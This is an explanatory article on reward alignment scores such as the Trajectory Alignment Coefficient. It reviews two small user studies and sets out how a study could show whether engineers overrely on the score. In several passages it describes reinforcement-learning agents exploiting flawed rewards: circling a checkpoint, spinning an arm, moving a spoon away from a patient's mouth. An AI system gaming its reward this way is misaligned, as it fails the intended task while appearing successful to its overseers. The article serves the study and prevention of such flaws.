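# Do reward alignment scores make engineers miss bad reward functions, and how would a study show it?

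## What a reward alignment score measures and what overreliance means

A reward alignment score is a single number that measures how well a reward function's ranking of an agent's behaviour agrees with a person's ranking. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers write the reward function, which determines how much reward the agent gets, and they often get it wrong. Researchers devised alignment scores to help engineers catch these mistakes before paying for training. But engineers who have a score may stop looking for the mistakes it misses. Psychologists have studied the same risk in pilots and radiologists, whose automated aids are usually right but sometimes badly wrong.

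### Rewards, returns and policies

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy self-driving example with three possible drives: the car arrives safely, stays parked, or crashes. Each drive is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of situations and actions from one run of the agent. At every step the reward function gives the agent a number, perhaps a small positive one for progress and a large negative one for a collision. The sum of these numbers over the trajectory is the return. Engineers usually discount later rewards, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than the same reward now. In the example, the safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and the crash −50. The agent learns a policy, which determines what it does in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

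Few policies lead to the same outcome every time. Suppose one gets the car to its destination 90% of the time and crashes it the other 10%. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Staying parked returns 0, so an agent that maximises this reward will choose the risky drive over staying parked. Most people would leave the car parked. Nobody intended this result, though the rewards of 10, −50 and 0 each look sensible alone.

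Published reward functions have had worse flaws. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) took nine reward functions from research papers on autonomous driving and compared the returns for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The paper also calculated how rarely a policy would have to crash for each function to rank driving above staying parked. None of the nine required a policy to crash less often than drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do, though one came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

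Engineers usually look for such a fault by training an agent and watching what it does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which presents a benchmark for automated reward design, describes a loop of proposing a reward function, training a policy on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the function. Language models now often propose the functions. In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote eight reward functions for a task in which a robot has to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

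Eight million training steps is a lot for finding out which of eight short programs was any good, and harder tasks need more. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that training results can also mislead. An unstable or poorly tuned learning algorithm can make a good reward function look bad, and a flawed reward function can look good because the agent has found a way to collect reward without doing the job. Engineers therefore need to measure true performance, or how well the trained policies do the intended task, separately from the reward. Even that measure can be poor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that did well on the benchmark's own measure of scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe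 pain.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is the reward alignment score that researchers have so far tested with users. It requires no training on the candidate reward function. A domain expert looks at a set of trajectories and ranks them, or marks the better one in each of a number of pairs. The candidate function assigns a return to each of the same trajectories, which produces a second ranking. The TAC then compares the two rankings pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same trajectory on top, and discordant if they put opposite ones on top. The formula is a standard statistic for agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

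$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here P is the number of concordant pairs, Q is the number of discordant pairs, X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's judgment. The TAC ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement. A TAC of 0 then means that the reward function matches the expert on half the pairs, the same as random guessing would on average.

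The driving example has four outcomes once the risky drive joins the other three, and four outcomes make six pairs.

| Pair, with returns | The person ranks higher | The reward function ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drive (10), risky drive (4) | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Safe drive (10), parked (0) | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Safe drive (10), crash (−50) | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Risky drive (4), parked (0) | Parked | Risky drive |
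| Risky drive (4), crash (−50) | Risky drive | Risky drive |
| Parked (0), crash (−50) | Parked | Parked |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the TAC is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. The one disagreement is over whether a 10% chance of a crash is better than staying parked, which is what a safety reviewer would most want to know about this reward function.

With a crash penalty of −90, the risky drive averages exactly 0 and ties with staying parked. That leaves five concordant pairs and one tie, which raises the TAC to 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. At −100, the risky drive falls below staying parked and the TAC is a perfect 1. A penalty of only −1 leaves every ordering in the table unchanged, so the TAC stays at 0.67. The TAC depends only on order, and it counts every pair equally, whether the pair concerns a bumpy ride or a collision.

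Ignoring the sizes makes sense because two quite different reward functions can rank all behaviour identically, and a useful score should treat them as equal. Muslimani and colleagues proved that the TAC does not change when an engineer multiplies every reward by the same positive number. They also proved that it does not change under potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning in which the agent gets a bonus for reaching a promising situation and loses it on leaving. The second result holds only if the trajectories in each comparison begin from the same distribution of starting situations.

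Flaws in the expert's ranking or in the choice of trajectories also affect the score. Muslimani and colleagues tested the score in a small grid world, where scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. With 100 trajectories, the correlation rose to 0.98. The TAC needed more data in a racing simulator, where it predicted preferences clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences (*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, 2025). Sample size is less of a problem when a computer supplies the reference ranking. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses 500 trajectories to compare learned reward functions with a known correct one, on tasks such as insulin dosing and highway driving.

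Several other scores measure distance from a known correct reward function, which an engineer designing a new one does not have, and some give only a yes-or-no result. The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) requires only trajectory comparisons. It uses them to build a series of progressively better policies, then checks whether the candidate reward function ranks those policies in the right order. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the PPAC, argue that this is a finer test than the TAC's pairwise one.

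### Overreliance, and the two errors it leads to

The person at risk of relying too much on a score is the reviewer, the engineer who chooses, tunes or approves a reward function. A reviewer can read the code, watch clips of trajectories, or work out a few returns by hand as in the table above. Once a score is on the screen, these checks start to feel optional. Often they are, because the score is right and more checking would have changed nothing, so relying on a good aid should not count as a fault.

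Overreliance means following or leaning on an aid when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to act differently. The condition that the person could have done better matters for reward review because a reviewer might have approved the faulty function even without the score. In that case, the score failed to help but did not make the reviewer's decision worse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what reviewers decide without the score. Underreliance, the opposite failure, means disregarding an aid that is right.

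Trust is a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to work well. It influences reliance but doesn't determine it. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also lean on aids to save time or effort, so a reviewer with forty candidates to check may follow a score while doubting it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, describes students who guessed that an automated monitoring aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They still missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without an aid did, so a questionnaire about trust would have wrongly suggested that they relied on it too little.

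Skitka calls the tendency behind such results automation bias. People use an automated aid as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves. She distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not signal it, from commission errors, in which they act on the aid's wrong advice. They may do so although other available information contradicts the advice, or without checking that information. Ibrahim and colleagues treat automation bias as one of several mechanisms behind overreliance and say that writers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. That usage is too narrow for reward review, where omission errors may well be more common.

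Suppose a driving reward function rewards progress in a way that lets the car collect more reward by driving in circles than by reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common loophole. If none of the expert's trajectories includes driving in circles, the function can still get a perfect alignment score of 1. A reviewer who sees that score and approves the function without reading the code makes an omission error, because they miss a detectable defect that the score did not reflect.

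As an example of a commission error, suppose a reviewer chooses between two candidate reward functions with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The first ranks the risky drive above staying parked. The second ranks those two correctly and disagrees with the expert only about minor matters of comfort. The reviewer could see the first one's mistake by comparing the returns on the screen, but picks it because its score is higher.

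The cockpit distinction between omission and commission errors does not carry over perfectly to alignment scores. A warning system can stay silent, but an alignment score is always a number, so a high score for a function with a hidden defect is partly a missing warning and partly bad advice. Which error an observer can see depends on the reviewer's task. Omission errors can show up when the reviewer approves or rejects a single function. A forced choice between two functions mostly exposes commission errors, because the scores always favor one function unless they tie.

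### Workload, and the question that remains

Studies of the TAC have also measured how hard the work felt, using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance. In the standard procedure, described in NASA's manual, each rating runs from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, each rating is multiplied by its scale's weight, and the sum is divided by 15. For example, a mental demand rating of 80 with a weight of 5 adds about 27 points.

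Researchers often simplify this. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) used a modified version with ratings from 1 to 7 and some extra questions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) took an unweighted average of the six scales. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable.

More importantly, the NASA-TLX measures felt workload, and even its performance scale is the person's own opinion. A lower workload could mean that the score saved reviewers unnecessary work, but it could equally mean that they stopped doing the checks that would have caught a bad reward function. A reviewer who approves the circling car's reward function in ten seconds, and feels fine about it, will report a very low workload.

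In two small user studies, engineers who saw the TAC made better choices and reported less workload. Both results could hold even if the score makes reviewers worse in the cases where it misleads them. In an invented example, a score points the right way in 90 of 100 decisions. Without the score, reviewers decide correctly 70% of the time on either kind, so they get 63 of the 90 right and 7 of the other 10. With it, they get 86 of the 90 right and 2 of the 10. Their total rises from 70 to 88, although they now get most of the ten misleading cases wrong. A study that reported only the total would show an 18-point improvement and miss this decline. The students in Skitka's study showed the same pattern, doing better overall with the aid and worse on the events it missed.

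## What the user studies of the score found and could not detect

Calarina Muslimani of the University of Alberta led both user studies of the TAC, each with 11 participants. In the 2025 study, engineers chose between ready-made reward functions for a small grid world. In the 2026 study, they set the weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft. Other researchers already use the TAC without showing it to an engineer. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, for example, discards low-scoring reward functions before training. The evidence on how engineers behave when they see the score therefore comes from Muslimani's two small studies.

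### Choosing between reward functions in a grid world

The grid world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 4 × 4 board with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry on as few steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, so a good agent has to keep leaving the food to drink. The best policy keeps the agent not hungry for only about 96 of the 200 steps in an episode.

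A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Muslimani and colleagues took their candidates from a collection that people had written for an earlier experiment, and added rescaled versions. Agents trained on one candidate, with the values −5, 1.5, 3.25 and 5, stayed fed for about one step per episode. Changing the 1.5 to 0 raises that to about 32 steps. The original values look reasonable, with a large penalty at one end and a large reward at the other, so this difference is hard to predict from the numbers alone.

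All 11 participants had done research in reinforcement learning, and three had also used it professionally. They learned the rules, took a short quiz, and watched clips of 12 trajectories that a domain expert had supposedly ranked. They then made four choices in each of three conditions, each time picking which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. In one condition they saw only the functions, and in another they also saw each function's TAC. In the third they saw the functions, the TAC, and a plot of the expert's ranking of the trajectories beside the function's ranking, showing where the two disagreed.

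Muslimani and colleagues determined the right answers by training agents on every reward function, using three learning algorithms with 18 settings each and ten random seeds per setting. A choice was correct if the chosen function led to better performance than the alternative, both at the end of training and over training as a whole.

| Average per participant | Functions only | With the score | With the score and plot |
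|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Time for the four choices, in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

With 44 choices in each condition, participants made about 15 mistakes without the score, three with it, and two with the score and plot. The differences in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. Participants with the score also took about half as long, but this difference was not significant. The p-values for time were 0.04 for the score alone and 0.07 for the score with the plot, and Muslimani and colleagues had lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to allow for multiple comparisons. They also note that the times exclude ranking the trajectories, which a real expert would have to do first.

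In the published abstract, Muslimani and colleagues summarise these results as a 41% higher success rate and a workload 1.5 times lower. The 41% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 28 percentage points. The 1.5 slightly understates the difference in workload, since 3.19 divided by 1.96 is about 1.6.

The abstract's third headline figure, that 82% of users preferred the metric, comes from a vote at the end of the session, when participants chose the best of the three conditions on several criteria. Nine of the 11 (82%) said that one of the two conditions with the score gave the most useful information, and the abstract's figure combines those two conditions. If everyone had voted at random, the score conditions would have received two-thirds of the votes on average, and nine or more of the 11 participants would have chosen one of them about 23% of the time. On the other criteria, ten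 participants chose a score condition as the least mentally demanding, ten chose one as the best for improving their understanding of the reward functions, and all 11 chose one as making the decision easiest.

In written answers, eight of the 11 participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. One said it "let me see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Two participants liked the score on its own least of the three versions, because a single number gave them too little to go on. The plot hardly changed accuracy, but a reviewer can compare it with the clips to find out what the disagreement is about, which isn't possible with only a score of 0.8.

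The averages also hide large differences between participants. Without the score, six of the 11 did no better than chance. Six spent longer without it than with it and still chose worse. But three got every choice right without the score, and were faster than when they had both the score and the plot. A misleading score could have reduced those three participants' accuracy the most.

Muslimani and colleagues do not report whether they varied the order of the conditions. If the condition without the score always came first, practice would have inflated the score's benefit. If it came last, memory could have shrunk the benefit, because participants could have recognised bad functions they had already seen get low scores. Just two functions were, between them, the worse option in eight of the 12 pairs. Still, a drop from 15 mistakes to three is probably too large to attribute to practice, and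 the participants were people who work with reward functions, so this is good evidence that the score helps engineers choose between reward functions when the score is correct.

### Tuning a reward function for Lunar Lander

Engineers in the 2026 study had to set the weights of a reward function themselves, which is harder than choosing between two finished functions. They worked on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its reward function is a weighted sum of eight components: changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashing, and landing safely. The sign of a weight matters as much as its size, because a negative weight on the change in distance rewards the lander for approaching the pad and a positive one rewards it for moving away.

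One of the authors acted as the domain expert, watching 148 pairs of clips without any numbers and picking the better trajectory in each. Between two good landings, the expert preferred the faster one. Between two failures, the expert preferred, for example, a quick crash to one that came after hovering and burning fuel. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, drawn at random. They then set weights, looked at the feedback, and revised the weights as often as they liked.

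Muslimani and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one condition, so that nobody carried over experience from the other. The five controls saw the returns that their weights gave to both trajectories in every pair. The other six saw the same returns plus the TAC. Muslimani and colleagues then trained five agents on each person's final function and tested those agents in 125 landing attempts in total. An attempt succeeded if the lander came down safely with at least one leg between the flags.

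Reward functions from the group with the score succeeded in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the control group. Average workload was 2.81 with the score and 4.07 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-values are 0.042 for success and 0.018 for workload, and both match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, which would keep the one for workload below 0.05 but raise the one for success to about 0.08.

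The averages are also fragile. One control wrote a function that succeeded in 99% of attempts, and the other four wrote functions that never succeeded, so the control group's 20% comes entirely from one person. The individual results are more informative. Here they are in order of final score:

| Group | Final TAC | Successful landings | Rounds of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
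| With the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The lowest scores in the table correctly identify bad reward functions. The lander never landed on the pad with any of the three functions that score below 0.5, and all three contain a weight with the wrong sign. Two of them reward the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewards it for crashing. An engineer who saw a score of 0.24 would have good reason to look for a mistake like that.

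A high score is much less informative. Eight of the 11 functions score at least 0.60, and three of those eight succeed in fewer than one attempt in five. The function that scores 0.73 succeeds in 17% of attempts, while the one that scores 0.62 succeeds in all of them. Lunar Lander's default reward function also scores 0.62 and succeeds every time. Six participants wrote functions that score higher than the default, but five of those succeed less often than it does, and the sixth succeeds equally often.

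The table also gives a rough idea of how often the score would mislead someone choosing between two of these functions. The 11 functions make 55 pairs, and in 39 of them the success rates differ by more than ten percentage points. In six of those 39 pairs, or 15%, the worse function has the higher score. These are too few functions for a reliable rate, and nobody selected them to be representative, but the score can evidently mislead even when the functions weren't designed to make it do so.

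Optimising the score harder did not remove the problem. In the same paper, Muslimani and colleagues had a program learn the weights by maximising a smooth version of the TAC. Its ten reward functions scored between 0.81 and 0.88, at least as high as the best participant's, but averaged 70% success.

The comparison with the controls was demanding in one respect, because controls could count the agreement with the expert themselves by checking the list of returns to see which trajectory had the higher return in each of the 15 pairs. The score would then only save them the counting. If that small help improved the final reward functions, engineers may well be bad at keeping count while they adjust eight weights.

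Some of the advantage of participants who saw the score may also have come from extra data. With 15 pairs and no ties, the TAC moves in steps of 2/15, so it can be 0.60, 0.73 or 0.87 but nothing in between. Most of the final scores in the table are not possible values for 15 pairs, and they fit the expert's full set of 148 pairs much better. If the score on the screen was also computed from all 148, it gave participants information about 133 pairs that the controls never saw. The study supports the idea that the score helps with tuning, but less firmly than the grid-world study supports the idea that it helps with choosing.

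### Why neither study could reveal overreliance

A study can detect overreliance only when the aid is wrong, and the score had few chances to be wrong in the grid-world study. Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, and used the same measure to decide which choices were correct. The ranking therefore contained no mistakes or oversights and matched the study's standard exactly. The score could still mislead if the 12 trajectories poorly represented what agents would do after training, but not because the expert's preferences were wrong. Muslimani and colleagues themselves warn that preferences which do not reflect what a person really believes could mislead the design process.

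The researchers also chose pairs with a clear winner. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function stayed fed for fewer than two steps per episode on average, while those trained on the better one stayed fed for between 30 and 52. Only one pair was close, at 39 steps against 31. During the study, the researchers replaced a pair to make the two functions more distinct. This makes sense for a first test of whether the score helps, since a choice between nearly equal functions has no meaningful right answer. But a score from 12 trajectories is most likely to favour the wrong function when the two are close.

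In all 12 pairs, the worse function also has the higher second number, which appears to be the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent rewarded in that state can stay by the water and never eat. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have made all 12 choices correctly without the score, and perhaps the three participants with perfect results did. So the study tested engineers on essentially one kind of mistake, and the score evidently helped people who had missed it.

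Muslimani and colleagues describe no pairs in which they deliberately made the score misleading. They list how well each function performed but not its score, so a reader cannot check directly whether the worse function in any pair had the higher score. The number of mistakes allows a rough estimate of how many pairs were misleading in this way. Participants made about 88 choices with a score on the screen and got about five wrong. If the researchers spread the pairs evenly over the conditions, each pair accounts for about seven of the 88 choices. One misleading pair on which nearly everyone followed the score would fit those numbers. Two such pairs would have produced about 15 mistakes, so two are possible only if participants often chose against the score. Even if there was one misleading pair, seven choices would be far too few to measure the effect of a misleading score.

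If the better reward function always had the higher score, a participant who looked only at the two scores and picked the higher one would have got every choice right, while the real participants averaged 93%. This participant would also have finished in seconds and reported hardly any workload. Relying on the score alone would therefore have produced the best result in the study on every measure, even though it is the habit that would do the most damage when a score is misleading.

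Participants could go back to the expert's ranking and the clips at any time. A record of how often they did so in each condition might have shown whether they had stopped checking, but the paper doesn't include one. The time per choice fell from about 165 seconds to 84, but that is as ambiguous as the drop in workload. The researchers also had questions about whether participants trusted the expert and the information on the screen. They mention not asking two early participants these questions, which implies that the other nine answered them, but they report none of the answers. Trust is not the same as reliance, but the answers could still have shown whether the three people who did perfectly without the score were also the most sceptical of it.

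Misleading scores did occur in the Lunar Lander study, as the table shows, but no participant had to choose between the reward functions that received them or decide whether to approve one. Each participant saw scores only for their own weights. Neither study let participants train an agent and watch it, which is the usual way to check a reward function.

Some of the Lunar Lander results count slightly against the idea that a score makes people careless. Participants with the score averaged 44 rounds of tuning, compared with about 50 for the controls, so they did not stop much sooner. One of them submitted a function after 16 rounds with a score of only 0.42. The low score correctly indicated that the function was bad, but the participant either disregarded it or ran out of patience.

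The closest case to overreliance is the participant who submitted the function with a score of 0.73. That function rewards only a safe landing, so the agent has little to learn from until it happens to land. After 55 rounds of tuning, this person may have concluded from the score that the work was done. But Muslimani and colleagues have no result for the same person without the score. Four of the five controls wrote functions whose agents never landed on the pad, so this participant could easily have done worse without the score, in which case there was no overreliance.

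## Finding reward functions on which the score misleads

To study what engineers do when an alignment score is wrong, a researcher first needs reward functions on which it is wrong. Each one must have a score, a measured true performance, and a defect that a reviewer could have found without the score. Scores go wrong in at least five ways, and knowing these ways makes suitable reward functions faster to find.

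### Behaviour missing from the sample

Suppose the reward function for a racing game gives +1 each time the car crosses a checkpoint and +5 for finishing. The track has three checkpoints. An expert ranks four trajectories from best to worst: a finished lap, a car that stops after the third checkpoint, one that stops after the first, and one that never leaves the start. Without discounting, their returns are 8, 3, 1 and 0, which matches the expert's order, so the TAC is 1, the maximum.

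A trained agent might drive differently from all four of these. The car can cross the same checkpoint repeatedly, and if it circles one checkpoint 20 times, it earns a reward of 20. The expert ranks that trajectory above only the car that never moved. Adding it to the sample creates four new pairs, and the reward function ranks three of them incorrectly, because 20 is more than the 8, 3 and 1 earned by the trajectories the expert prefers. Seven pairs now agree and three disagree, so the TAC falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

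That looks like a clear warning only because the sample is so small. The TAC is 0.70 if the circling car is one of 12 trajectories and the function ranks the others correctly, and 0.96 if it is one of 100. With n trajectories the score is 1 − 4(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)), or roughly 1 − 4/n. But the trained agent's behaviour does not depend on n. If training finds the loophole, the agent will circle in every episode, because circling earns the most reward. So the score can be arbitrarily close to 1, even on a sample that includes the loophole, without limiting how badly the trained agent performs.

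Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, proved a similar result for a different measure. They consider robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as path length and jerkiness, and measure how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the user's true weights. Even when the match is nearly perfect, the loss from acting on the estimate has no upper bound. One reason is that the best path can change abruptly. A robot may pass an obstacle on the same side for a wide range of weights, then switch sides after a slight change in them. They also proved that weights that work well in one environment may do arbitrarily badly in another. Both theorems concern worst cases, but in simulations of three robot tasks, the average correlation between the match and the reward actually achieved was still only 0.41 to 0.45.

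Tien, He and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct experimental evidence in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted reward functions to 52,326 ranked pairs of trajectories, tested them on 1,770 new pairs, and then trained agents on the reward functions. If there are no ties, a reward function that ranks a share *a* of pairs correctly has a TAC of 2*a* − 1, and the second column here uses this formula.

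| Task for a robot arm | Test pairs ranked correctly | Equivalent TAC | Success after training | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.93 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 0.95 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.86 | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions, not weak training, caused the failures. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned function gave this a return of 45, compared with 3 for an agent that reached the target properly. Joint speed correlated slightly with success in the sampled trajectories, none of which contained such spinning. In the feeding task, nearly all the sampled trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The learned function therefore rewarded a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards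 the back of the patient's head.

These reward functions were neural networks, and a reviewer can't see such a mistake by reading a network's weights. But an engineer could easily make the feeding mistake in handwritten code by leaving out an absolute value. The mistake would then be visible in one line, so it is a good model for a test item.

Which loopholes researchers miss depends on how they sample trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling from agents partly trained on different reward functions, but according to their appendix, the 12 trajectories in the grid-world study came from agents partly trained on the task's own measure of success. Such agents may do the task badly, but they are unlikely to happen on the behaviour that a flawed reward function encourages.

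All 12 also came from one layout of the board, with food and water in neighbouring corners. Whether a reward function works can depend on the layout. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for the same Hungry-Thirsty task, on a board of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's function, with the values −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, works in the easy layout, but in the hard one its best policy is to stay hungry by the water. A score calculated only from the easy layout may well not reveal this failure.

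The score also depends on the quality of the sampled trajectories. *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, scored human-written reward functions for this task on different groups of trajectories. It counted 78% of the functions as misaligned on the worst trajectories and only 5% on the best. The poster gives no cut-off for "misaligned", so the exact figures deserve little weight, but most reward functions will evidently look fine if the expert ranks only competent behaviour.

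### Mistakes in the expert's ranking

The score could also be perfect if the expert misjudged the circling car. Suppose the expert watches short clips, sees a car driving fast through a checkpoint, and ranks it first. The reward function also ranks it first, the two rankings agree on all ten pairs, and the TAC is back to 1.

Random labelling errors do less harm than a shared misconception like this. If an expert mislabels each pair with 10% probability, the expected TAC of every candidate shrinks by a fifth, so 1 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.48. The better candidate usually still scores higher. In the Lunar Lander paper, Muslimani and colleagues proved a related result for learning a reward function by maximising a smooth version of the score. In the limit, random errors do not change which function is best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some function fits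 all the correct labels.

Systematic errors make the score favour the wrong reward function, and more data does not remove them. The most likely source is something the expert cannot see. For example, an expert who ranks video clips of a care robot cannot tell that it is pressing on the patient's arm with dangerous force. To make this a fair test item, a researcher has to give reviewers the missing information, such as a written force limit and a plot of the forces. Otherwise the reviewers cannot see the problem either, and following the score is not overreliance.

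### Grave and trivial disagreements count the same

With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and each wrongly ranked pair lowers the TAC by 0.03. Suppose a driving reward function's only mistake is to rank a trajectory in which the car hits a cyclist just above one in which it stops too late at a junction. Its TAC is 0.97. A second function ranks that pair correctly but reverses the expert's ranking on five pairs that differ only in how smoothly the car brakes. Its TAC is 0.85, so the function that misranks the collision gets the higher score.

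In the self-driving example that scored 0.67, the one wrong pair was also the one that mattered. Choosing samples for variety makes this problem worse, because many of the pairs then compare one failure with another. The Lunar Lander expert had to choose between different kinds of crash, and the score gives those choices as much weight as the choice between a crash and a landing.

These cases are convenient for a study because the defect is visible in the data. A reviewer who has the returns, or a plot of the two rankings, can find where the rankings differ and judge how serious the difference is.

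### The score varies with the sample

Two researchers who each draw 12 trajectories from the same source will get different scores. Muslimani and colleagues measured how much this affects the ranking of 54 reward functions, 31 of them from the collection by Booth and colleagues. They ranked all 54 by their scores on a small sample, compared that ranking with the one from 1,200 trajectories, and repeated this 50 times for each sample size. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which, apart from ties, converts directly into the share of pairs of reward functions that the small sample puts in the wrong order.

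| Trajectories | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Pairs of functions in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.131 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.105 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.036 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.009 | 1% |

For a sample of 12 trajectories that is one standard deviation worse than average, the correlation is 0.72, which means about 14% of the pairs of reward functions are in the wrong order. Most of these reversals probably involve functions with nearly equal scores, so the choice between them may hardly matter. The correlations also can't reveal loopholes, because the 1,200 trajectories came from the same source as the small samples and would omit the same behaviour.

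Researchers can easily make misleading items by using sampling error. They can draw many samples of 12 and keep one in which the worse reward function happens to score higher. They should report this selection, since a sample chosen this way is not typical.

### Rewards that rank well but teach badly

The racing engineer could close the loophole by removing the checkpoint bonus, leaving only +5 for a finished lap. On the original four trajectories, the new function ties the three unfinished laps, so its TAC is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71, lower than the old function's 1. Adding the circling car to the sample reverses the order, with 0.63 for the new function and 0.4 for the old one. If agents can learn to finish the track without the bonus, the four-trajectory version can be used as a misleading item without further changes.

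But they may not be able to. An agent that has never finished a lap gets 0 for every attempt, whether it nearly finished or never moved, so it has nothing to learn from. The Lunar Lander function that rewards only safe landings has the same weakness.

The problem can occur even when the ranking is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied it in language models, which developers often train on a learned reward. The training method samples answers from the current model and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the model's likely answers all receive nearly the same reward, each training step changes the model very little. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that a reward that ranks every answer correctly can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while one that ranks almost every answer wrongly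 can produce it quickly.

They then tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They compressed the true reward, shrinking the differences between answers but keeping their order. Over six passes through the data, the compressed reward improved the model much more slowly than learned rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own answers correctly. All the rewards were on a common scale, so units don't explain the difference. With longer training on the less accurate rewards, however, the true reward levels off sooner and can start to fall.

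Whether a sparse reward is a defect depends on the task, the training budget, and the instructions reviewers receive. Booth and colleagues report that all the algorithms they offered could learn Hungry-Thirsty from its sparse measure of success, although 97% of their participants added other rewards. A reviewer told to pick the function that best matches the expert's preferences could correctly pick one that no agent can learn from. For these items, reviewers need to be told to pick the function that will produce the better agent.

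### Collecting and checking the test items

The first step is to gather candidate reward functions. The ones Booth and colleagues collected are public, and they are especially suitable because nobody planted the mistakes in them. The participants, most of them PhD students, were trying to train the best agent they could. By Booth and colleagues' test, 53% of the participants submitted a function that failed to encode the task, mainly because they chose each number by judging how good a situation is, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time.

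One participant, for instance, gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this function is to drink forever, although the function looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty on about one step in 11, so over 200 steps it collects roughly 182 × 0.3 − 18 × 1, or 36. An agent that eats successfully on 60 steps, is hungry on the other 140, and is also thirsty on half of those would collect only 60 + 21 − 70 = 11. A reviewer could work this out in a few minutes, but the score may not reveal it if no trajectory in the sample stays at the water.

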